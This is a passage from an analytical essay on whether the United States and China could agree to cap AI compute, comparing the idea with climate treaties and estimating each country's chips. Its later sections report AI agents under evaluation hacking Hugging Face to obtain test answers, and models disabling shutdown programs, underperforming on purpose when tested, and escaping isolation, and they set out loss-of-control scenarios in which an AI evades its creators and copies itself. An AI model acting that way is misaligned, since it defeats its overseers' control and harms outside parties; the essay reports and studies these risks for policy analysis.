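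The American record fits their argument well. Byrd and Wendell Ford of Kentucky both represented coal states, and Ford told the Senate that the treaty would put miners out of work. In his letter to the senators, Bush dwelt on electricity prices and on the coal that then supplied more than half of American power. The United States joined Paris under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump, while China's economic and military position changed far more gradually. Volcovici reports that the Democrats who went to Antalya promised another return, "with humility", although China is a stronger competitor now than when the United States first joined.

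The 95–0 vote is harder to explain by domestic conflict, which should have split the Senate. But Kerry pointed out during the debate that the resolution's sponsors disagreed about nearly everything else. Some accepted the science and wanted a stronger treaty, while others wanted no treaty at all. Their only common ground for voting against the existing plan was its exemption for China. That objection also appealed to voters with no stake in coal, so rivalry may have done more to build the coalition than to motivate its leaders.

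Other governments' responses to the American exit provide a further, rougher test. If fear of falling behind a free-riding rival governed climate policy, most of them should have retreated too. CFi.CN reports that Britain and Japan kept to their plans, but the European Union loosened its phase-out of petrol cars, Canada dropped a consumer charge on carbon, and New Zealand cut its methane target. China announced its first absolute target in September 2025, when the American departure was already under way. Governments can clearly act without their main rival, though some of the retreats may have been easier to defend because the United States had retreated first.

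### When clean energy became an industry worth winning

Kerry was more hopeful about competition in 1997, when he told the Senate that if the United States was smart, "we will be the provider of these technologies to the world." China took that role instead. The International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) put China's share above 80% at every stage of making solar panels. The agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025* reported that China built more than 70% of the electric cars produced in 2024, and that it made over three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide.

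In the 1990s, climate treaties mostly divided the costs of cutting emissions. Given these shares, a promise by any country to cut emissions is now also likely to mean orders for Chinese factories. China therefore has a commercial reason to support climate agreements, apart from any concern about the climate or claim to fairness.

The earlier burden-sharing example can include this. There, an even split left the United States and China each 1 unit better off, and the United States then took over an amount t of China's cost. Suppose China also earns a profit of b from selling clean equipment. With k, the weight on relative gains, the deal is worth this much to the United States:

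U = (1 − t) − k(2t + b)

With k = 1, the United States accepts as long as t is no more than (1 − b)/3. If b is zero, the limit is one third, as before, and if b is 0.5, it falls to one sixth. If b is 2, China would have to take on at least a third of a unit of the American cost, which is the reverse of CBDR. Even an equal split can now fail, because it no longer gives both countries equal gains.

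Cheap equipment also helps the buyer. If Chinese panels save the United States an amount s on its own cuts, its gain rises by s and the gap shrinks by s. With k = 1, a saving half as large as China's profit therefore cancels the whole effect. Tariffs that keep the panels out would remove that saving but leave China its profits from sales to other countries.

Americans disagree about what this industrial contest requires. David Widawsky, in the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026), argues that leaving the climate convention "gives away American advantage for nothing in return". Hill, in *Trump's UN Speech Cannot Steer the Global Climate Effort*, likewise expects China to benefit from the American retreat. Semafor's *The China-sized hole in Trump's security plan* explains that the administration would rather beat its rivals in fossil and nuclear energy. Trump has suggested that China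 sells wind turbines to foreigners but has few wind farms of its own, which would suggest that it is tricking its customers. *Trump Misleads on Climate Change and Renewables at U.N*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project, corrects this claim by showing that China also installs turbines at home.

Dependence on Chinese factories could become a security problem, and under the White House strategy the United States must never rely on an outside power for core components. But China has less leverage than a fuel supplier would, because a solar panel keeps producing electricity if its maker stops exporting, while a gas-fired plant needs daily fuel deliveries.

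Rivalry in climate policy has grown since 1997, but some of it, the competition over clean technology, now helps the treaties. When Chinese and American firms compete to sell batteries, batteries get cheaper, which lowers every country's cost of cutting emissions. Competition over AI chips would hinder a compute cap, because each side would have more chips to give up and a stronger reason to keep them.

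### Emissions as a by-product

The remaining contrast arises because no government wants emissions for their own sake. Kerry illustrated this in 1997 with sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Between 1985 and 1995, American electricity use grew almost in step with the economy, but sulphur dioxide emissions fell sharply because power companies emitted less for each unit of electricity they produced.

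Carbon dioxide was much harder to separate from energy production. Bush noted in 2001 that there was no commercial technology for capturing and storing it, and solar power was still expensive. Limiting carbon was therefore close to limiting energy, and so industry and ultimately national strength. Senators who treated it that way were not unreasonable. The by-product argument is stronger today than it was at Kyoto because the alternatives to coal have improved.

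Replacing fossil fuels is still hardest for armed forces, since a fighter jet needs liquid fuel. Hagel asked the Senate how a treaty would affect military operations, and the Pentagon raised the same concern within the government. According to the National Security Archive, the United States pushed hard to exclude military operations from the treaty because the Pentagon insisted on it, despite State Department concerns. Negotiators at Kyoto left emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, along with those from fuel sold for international shipping and aviation.

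That concession exempted the emissions most closely tied to national power, but it left nearly all emissions open to bargaining, because the American military used less than 2% of the country's energy. A similar exemption would ruin a compute cap. The chips that train a commercial model can also train a military one, and military projects are the ones a rival would most want to limit.

The 2025 strategy argues that cheap and abundant energy will help maintain the American lead in AI. If so, a strict emissions limit could slow the growth of computing power, depending on the supply of low-carbon electricity. The strategy lists nuclear power beside oil, gas and coal, and chips run equally well on electricity from any of them. An emissions limit would therefore constrain AI only where low-carbon power was too scarce, too expensive or too slow to build, whereas a compute cap would constrain it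 whatever the source of electricity.

### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Better algorithms can partly substitute for compute. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, a developer could match a model's performance two years later with an eighth of the original compute. A country under a cap would therefore still make progress, and one with fewer chips could make up for part of the shortfall with better algorithms.

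Such a country would have to keep its methods secret, however. Suppose, as before, that the United States has five times as many chips as China. If both countries can use a new algorithm that doubles what every chip can do, both gain, but the ratio stays at five to one. To match the United States, China would need algorithms five times as efficient as the American ones, which at the estimated rate is a lead of about 19 months, with a plausible range of 12 to 33 months. Keeping a lead that long would be difficult when researchers publish, change jobs and study each other's models. Finding better algorithms also requires experiments that use chips.

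A country with enough solar power loses little by accepting a limit on coal, but a country with a better algorithm may give up more by switching off a chip, because the algorithm makes each chip more productive. In economic terms, solar power is a substitute for coal, while algorithms are partly a substitute for chips and partly a complement to them. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement of language models over the period they studied.

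The objection based on algorithmic progress is strongest when a cap lasts for years. If algorithms improved at the central rate for four years, a fixed amount of compute could do work that would have needed 64 times as much at the start. A five-to-one gap in chips might then matter less, provided the smaller stock had become large enough to achieve some ability that both countries wanted. The country that was behind could then accept fewer chips with less worry.

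## How much power would a compute cap divide between the United States and China?

The earlier examples used an invented five-to-one American lead in chips. The real lead is probably larger, though its size depends on whether one counts chips inside a country, chips its companies own or chips they rent. The American lead in AI models is much smaller, and analysts disagree about how much military power either lead brings.

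### Who has the chips

Many of the best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. This makes g, defined earlier as the American share of the two countries' combined compute minus the Chinese share, about 0.76.

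The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71%, 14 times as much as the Chinese companies. These estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and they exclude smuggled chips. They also measure who owns chips rather than who uses them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, and most leading AI developers rent their chips.

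Smuggled chips make up a large share of China's compute. Analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Drawing mainly on indictments and press reports, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million.

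That total leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs identity checks on customers, or something similar, to learn how buyers get around its controls. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the compute inside China could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, but the United States is far ahead even at the higher figure.

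The gap in production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which shipped in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% allowing for error in the estimates.

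Epoch AI based the Huawei figure on memory, the part in shortest supply. It estimated that Huawei could build 750,000 chips with a slower, more common type of memory and 430,000 with leftover Samsung stock and parts smuggled in 2025. The other 320,000 would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory and further smuggled parts. Huawei will probably use up its foreign stockpile this year, and with Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

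Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other Chinese designers, but it also leaves out Google's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports shipments of Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

### Is China a "near-peer"?

American officials often call China a "near-peer", meaning a rival almost as strong as the United States. The term fits AI models fairly well. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464 (The Next Web 2026, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index). A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

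The Next Web also describes the gap as less than three percent, but that percentage isn't very meaningful because the scale has no natural zero. Arena is a weak guide to military value because most of its users don't ask the models to do military tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that American systems are "at least several months ahead", but acknowledges that this is uncertain. The paper appeared in May, after Anthropic had given selected partners Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. The Arena scores predate that release, so they may understate the American lead. Neither comparison can fully account for models that companies keep private.

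China's models can be so close to America's with so few chips partly because American developers don't use all of America's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses disclosed electricity capacity to estimate that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese developer needs to keep up with a company of that size rather than with the whole American stock, though it must share China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents with every other Chinese user.

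Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, a cap that slowed American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to copy.

The United States and China are "near-peers" in conventional military power, though not at all in chips. China is well ahead in some military areas, such as shipbuilding, and it built its shipyards without a lead in AI compute. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes China's manufacturing and defence industrial base as more than twice as large as America's, with more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity.

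### The limits already in force

The United States already limits China's compute by restricting which chips companies may sell there. Under a rule from January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews export licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on a measure of processing power called TPP and have limited memory bandwidth. It will usually refuse licences for faster chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip licensed for sale to China, scores about 15,800, while the company's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify for case-by-case review.

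The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also excludes military users and caps shipments of any product to China at half the amount shipped to American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that this could allow up to a million chips, or about four times the compute that China could manufacture in a year. That multiple now looks too high, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and a million H200s would be only slightly more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei.

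Few of these chips have arrived. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that several received about 10,000 H200s each. But Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent even better chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November now requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million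 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold is about 760 chips.

The rule applies worldwide and adds together data centres that share work over a network. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because the US government fears buyers there will pass them on. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

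China would therefore negotiate a compute cap while already under a one-sided limit that Washington could tighten or loosen at any time. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. How much computing power China can expect without a deal depends on American export policy as well as its own factories.

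### Which country each cap would stop first

A ceiling on each training run would affect the owners of the largest clusters first. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to see which buildings were running and how much cooling they had. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

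The table shows how long each site would need to reach the ceilings in the published proposals. It uses the same chip speed as the earlier table and assumes that the whole site works on one model.

| Ceiling per training run | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9 months | 3 weeks |

The two lower ceilings would limit training runs in both countries, while the highest, 10^27 FLOP, would mostly limit those in the United States. In a 100-day run, Colossus 2 could perform five times that many operations, and Horinger only about a third. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still too few to reach the ceiling in 100 days. Huawei's less mature software would probably slow the run further.

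Chinese developers could reach the ceiling sooner by combining several sites. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which would roughly equal Horinger today. But TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

A ceiling of 10^27 would therefore give China a chance to catch up in the size of its largest models. The United States would keep its seven-to-one lead in total compute, so American companies could still run more experiments and serve more customers.

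A ceiling on chip stocks would limit that total. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States has 14 million. With a ceiling of 14 million for each country, the United States would have to stop adding compute immediately, and China could expand sevenfold. China would still need to get the chips, which would take almost 14 years at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, or about four years if production doubled every year. China would gain much more from such a ceiling if the United States also relaxed its export controls.

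Under a cap of 2 million, China could keep all its compute, while the United States would have to switch off about 86% of its own. Most of that compute belongs to a few very large companies, which would fight the cap.

In the earlier example, China lost more from a freeze because it expected to catch up. Production in 2026 suggests that China will instead fall further behind. If the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's output this year, it will add about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, more than its assumed stock of 14 million. If China adds only Huawei's 880,000, the American lead will grow from seven to one to more than ten to one, and g will rise from 0.75 to 0.83.

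To keep the ratio at seven to one, China would have to add about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in the year. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would cover less than half of the shortfall. Smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers would add to China's total, but Google's and Amazon's own chips would also add to the American total. The calculation is rough, but the production gap is so large that the American lead would probably still widen.

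A freeze today would therefore stop the United States first and leave China closer to it than without a freeze. This is the case of a widening gap described earlier. If both governments expected g to reach 0.83, the United States would lose 0.08S from a freeze at 0.75 and China would gain the same amount, where S is what is at stake in the rivalry. Without a shared danger to reduce, only China would have a reason to sign.

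The result could be different for a long freeze. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations and to begin stacking their circuits vertically in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stay ahead until at least 2030 and doubts that China will have its own advanced chip-printing machines before then. China would therefore lose little from a freeze lasting three or four years. A permanent freeze would also cover the years in which China has its best chance of catching up, and Chinese leaders may be more optimistic about those years than Epoch AI is.

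The two governments would also have to agree on the level at which to freeze compute. China would have an incentive to claim more chips than it has, because a higher starting level would leave it room to grow, and the wide range of outside estimates would make the claim hard to disprove. China might also have to declare smuggled chips. Negotiators would need to decide which country's total includes a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American company and serves a Chinese one.

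### Do chips decide the contest?

How much either country would give up to change g depends on how much compute can increase its power. Anthropic makes a strong case that the increase can be large. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI.

Anthropic argues in a 2026 paper that a lead in compute tends to grow. With more chips, a developer can train better models and run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research, better models will help build their successors. Anthropic estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation.

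Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. However, the company gives up some revenue for its position by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Reuters reports that Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, lobbied for months before Washington eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026.

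The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that the countries that gained the most power were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies, whether or not they led in inventing them. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, and Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Neither overtook the United States, which trained more people to use machine tools and later computers, and used these technologies in more industries.

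If Ding is right, a lead of several months in the best model matters less than how many factories, hospitals and army units can use a good one. This doesn't necessarily favour China, because Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at developing them, and that outsiders overrate its power as a result.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its paper says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Chhabra warned that the United States could "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to use what the country invents. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise describes the rivalry as a test of each country's economic and political system.

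But adoption also takes chips, because every answer a model gives uses compute. The disagreement affects which cap would matter most. If the contest depends on having the best models, a cap on the size of training runs would remove much of the American advantage. If it depends on adoption, a country's total stock of chips matters more than its largest training run, and so do its engineers and factories, which no compute cap would limit.

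### What the two militaries do with AI

So far, the known military uses mostly support the view that adoption matters more. Anthropic's paper reports that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. The Chinese military evidently finds these models useful even though the United States has better ones.

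The American example with the clearest numbers is the Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers find targets in satellite images and other data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, a targeting team of about 20 people could roughly match the efficiency of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps achieved this through repeated exercises in which soldiers and engineers improved the software together. Image-recognition systems of this kind need far less compute than the largest language models.

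Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect AI's larger military effects to take time. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, partly by making the civilian economy more productive. They also find that these technologies give an advantage to armed forces backed by a strong industrial base. For AI, the relevant industrial base could be America's data centres or China's factories.

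Cyberattacks are the best evidence for Anthropic's side. Anthropic says that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with such a model could have found many of the same bugs first. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal here, because a new model can be put to work within weeks, and a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users install the fix. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the example shows a military use that depends directly on having the best model.

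Ding's critics could also fairly argue that the historical evidence is limited, because earlier technologies such as electricity didn't do the research that improved them. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small lead in compute could turn into a large one before the slower process of adoption had time to matter, and S would be much higher than that history suggests. This is probably the most important disagreement about what a compute cap would divide, and the military record so far isn't enough to settle it.

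A cap on training would leave both militaries with the AI they already have. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 can run on a single server with eight H200s, and Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only above 16 H100s. A strict ceiling would keep both sides from building much better AI. The military balance would then depend more on ships, missiles and factories, where Chhabra thinks China has the advantage. American military planners may therefore have more to lose than Chinese ones.

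## Does advanced AI also create a danger that both countries share?

Many researchers think advanced AI could cause disasters that harm both countries, whichever one built the system. Without this shared danger, a compute cap would be almost entirely a contest over power. In the earlier bargaining example, a cap was possible only if the shared danger was large enough compared with the stakes of the rivalry.

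### Three ways the harm could spread

The most extreme danger is loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines this as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system once it acts on its own. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how this could become a catastrophe if an AI evades its creators, gathers resources, copies itself and amasses power. A system that could copy itself to any connected computer would not be confined to the country that built it.

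The same paper describes a second route, in which a model gives an attacker the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction. Biological weapons are the clearest shared danger of this kind, because an infectious disease can spread to countries not involved in the attack. A cyberattack that runs out of control is a third shared danger, because Chinese and American companies use much of the same software.

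Holding back a dangerous AI system is partly a public good, since it benefits everyone, even those who did nothing to provide it. If an American developer delays such a system, people in Shanghai are safer too. But unlike a power company that gives up coal, the developer may also let a Chinese rival catch up.

A compute cap would reduce some of these dangers more than others. It would directly slow the development of systems that might escape control. It would do less to prevent biological attacks, because existing models would remain in use. Governments can also reduce that danger by other means, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

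### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, told Zhang Jing (2026) in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that the agents had found that downloading answers was quicker than working them out, and that several of them then cooperated to hack Hugging Face and get the answers they needed to complete the task.

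The UN panel, which has 40 members from all regions, made the incident the subject of its first brief. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

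Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would rely more on corporate liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. If they are right, each government could prevent many such incidents through its own courts and regulators, without a treaty. But a government has less incentive to regulate when some of the victims live abroad, so the externality would remain.

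The incident is good evidence that an AI system can attack an outsider without anyone ordering it to, but much weaker evidence that humans will lose control permanently, because people did stop these agents. The panel warns that people may not be able to stop more capable agents.

A Chinese company's technology also helped to contain an accident at an American one. According to Fortune (2026), safeguards on the first AI model that Hugging Face tried to use against the attack hindered its response team, so the company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. However, attackers can download open models as easily as defenders can.

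### Could winning the race be ruinous?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) are also reasons not to race. They assume, as a supporter of racing might, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. From these assumptions, they conclude that a race would increase three risks.

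The first risk is the pre-emptive war described earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The second is loss of control, because a system strong enough to defeat a foreign army might also overpower its own developers, and racing leaves less time to make it safe. The third is damage to liberal democracy, since whoever controlled the system might no longer need the consent of voters, courts or legislators.

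China's leaders could also fear a version of this third risk, even though they have no liberal democracy to protect. A company, general or party faction that controlled superintelligence might be able to push the rest of the leadership aside.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the size of the danger can change which dilemma the two countries face.

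Suppose countries A and B can each build a powerful AI system. If only one country builds one, it gains 15 points from its lead and the other loses 40, assuming that being dominated hurts more than dominating helps. If both build one, neither has a lead. Each system has its own chance of causing a disaster in which both countries lose 100 points. The table shows A's expected result.

| Who builds | 10% risk from each system | 30% risk from each system |
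|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +5 | −15 |
| Only B | −50 | −70 |
| Both | −19 | −51 |

With a 10% risk, A and B each do better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get −19 each, when they would have got 0 if neither had built. An agreement not to build would help both, but each would be tempted to cheat. With a 30% risk, A does better by holding back if B does, because 0 is better than −15. If A expects B to build, it still builds, because −51 is better than −70. The same is true of B, so inspections that convinced each side that the other had stopped could be enough to keep both from building.

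In this example the change comes at 15%, where the expected damage to the builder equals the value of the lead. Trust also requires both governments to believe the risk is that high. If A puts the risk at 30% but knows B puts it at 10%, A expects B to build and so builds too. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that in September President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". A Chinese leader who took the danger seriously would have to consider what Washington would do if Trump meant it.

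*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This kind of argument doesn't depend on either country being generous, so it is more relevant to two rivals than an appeal to fairness.

### Is the danger too uncertain to outweigh a lead?

Critics reply that governments can already see the benefits of a lead in AI, while nobody has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control or knows how likely one is. They argue that a government that gave up its lead to avoid a danger that turned out not to exist would have weakened its country without making it safer. Ma, who studies how to make self-improving AI safe, thinks talk of AI doom is exaggerated and sees AI as essentially a tool. But he also worries that strong agents could do real damage through cyberattacks,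 and he wants safety to advance together with capability.

The case for restraint can hold even when the risk is uncertain. In the example, racing left both countries worse off even at a 10% risk, so a critic has to argue that the risk is very small or that restraint would barely reduce it. At 1%, each country would lose only about 2 points by racing, and the trouble of negotiating and inspecting a cap might well outweigh that loss.

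A better objection is that a lead can make AI safer, because a developer that is far ahead can stop to fix problems without being overtaken. The News International reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown with China's cooperation, while also seeking to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and supporting export controls on chips. This approach works only if the leader slows down when it matters. China would also have to trust a rival to use its lead for safety, and the proposal gives it little reason to do so.

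The danger from AI and the advantage of leading in it may also grow together. If AI becomes strong enough to decide a war, losing control of it could be disastrous, but the advantage of winning the race would also be greater. If Ding is right that technology brings power mainly by spreading slowly through an economy, both the danger and the advantage are smaller. Whether more powerful AI would make a cap easier to agree on therefore depends on which grows faster, and so far there is little evidence either way.

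### Which dangers do Chinese authorities recognise?

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should ensure AI is "always under human control", according to Xinhua's full text of the speech (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, which also quotes him asking countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

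Chinese officials had voiced this concern before. MIRI's collection includes a 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Some Chinese scientists go further, including Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes and has warned of "existential risks" from AI. MIRI chose these statements because they are encouraging, so they don't show how seriously the government takes the danger.

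The most detailed official account is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, prepared the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five principles. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and that humans might be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction.

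TC260 also describes failures that the industry has reported. Some models kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown program. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. In some cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and into real external systems, as happened at Hugging Face. TC260 warns that agents pursuing a legitimate task could start cyberattacks by themselves and cause large-scale incidents without warning.

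The concern about loss of control has persisted across editions. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing attention to it in the 2025 version, so the concern is not just a response to the American warnings of September 2026.

But the framework also gives priority to AI development, and it isn't binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News (2026), in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260 also lists export controls as a safety risk alongside runaway agents, because the controls could cut off supplies of chips and software. Of these two risks, only runaway agents threaten both countries.

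A day before the framework came out, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay naming six risks from AI. A summary on the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) lists them. The last column of the table is an interpretation of whom each risk threatens.

| Risk | What Chen describes | Whom it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake videos and automated accounts spreading rumours | Communist Party rule |
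| Cyberattacks | AI finding software flaws and linking them into attacks | Both countries, though Chen stresses China's infrastructure |
| Espionage | Foreign agencies collecting data, and users sending it abroad | China, to a rival's benefit |
| Technology monopoly | Blacklists, export restrictions and closed systems | China and other buyers, to a rival's benefit |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms and unclear responsibility | Each country separately |
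| Warfare | AI finding targets faster and more precisely | Whichever military is weaker |

Of the six AI risks listed by Chen, a Chinese minister, only cyberattacks clearly resemble a shared danger, and even there he blames recent American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, for raising the threat. Loss of control isn't on the list. Political risk comes first, and Chen called it "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). An American government might even welcome some of the speech he wants to suppress.

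Chen's job helps explain the list, since his ministry exists to catch spies and protect the regime, whereas TC260 writes technical standards. In David Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen describes AI as an arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers". The two documents suggest that Chinese authorities recognise a shared danger but do not all put it first.

Other Chinese institutions also differ in how they treat the danger. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the danger of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The newsletter's September 2026 issue reports that China's AI regulator has flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The News International reports that Gabriel Wagner, who writes the newsletter,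 sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume.

Recognising the danger doesn't commit China to a cap. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown at about the same time as it issued its warnings. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The Guardian that neither government appeared ready for a real loss of control.

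### How similar is the danger to climate change?

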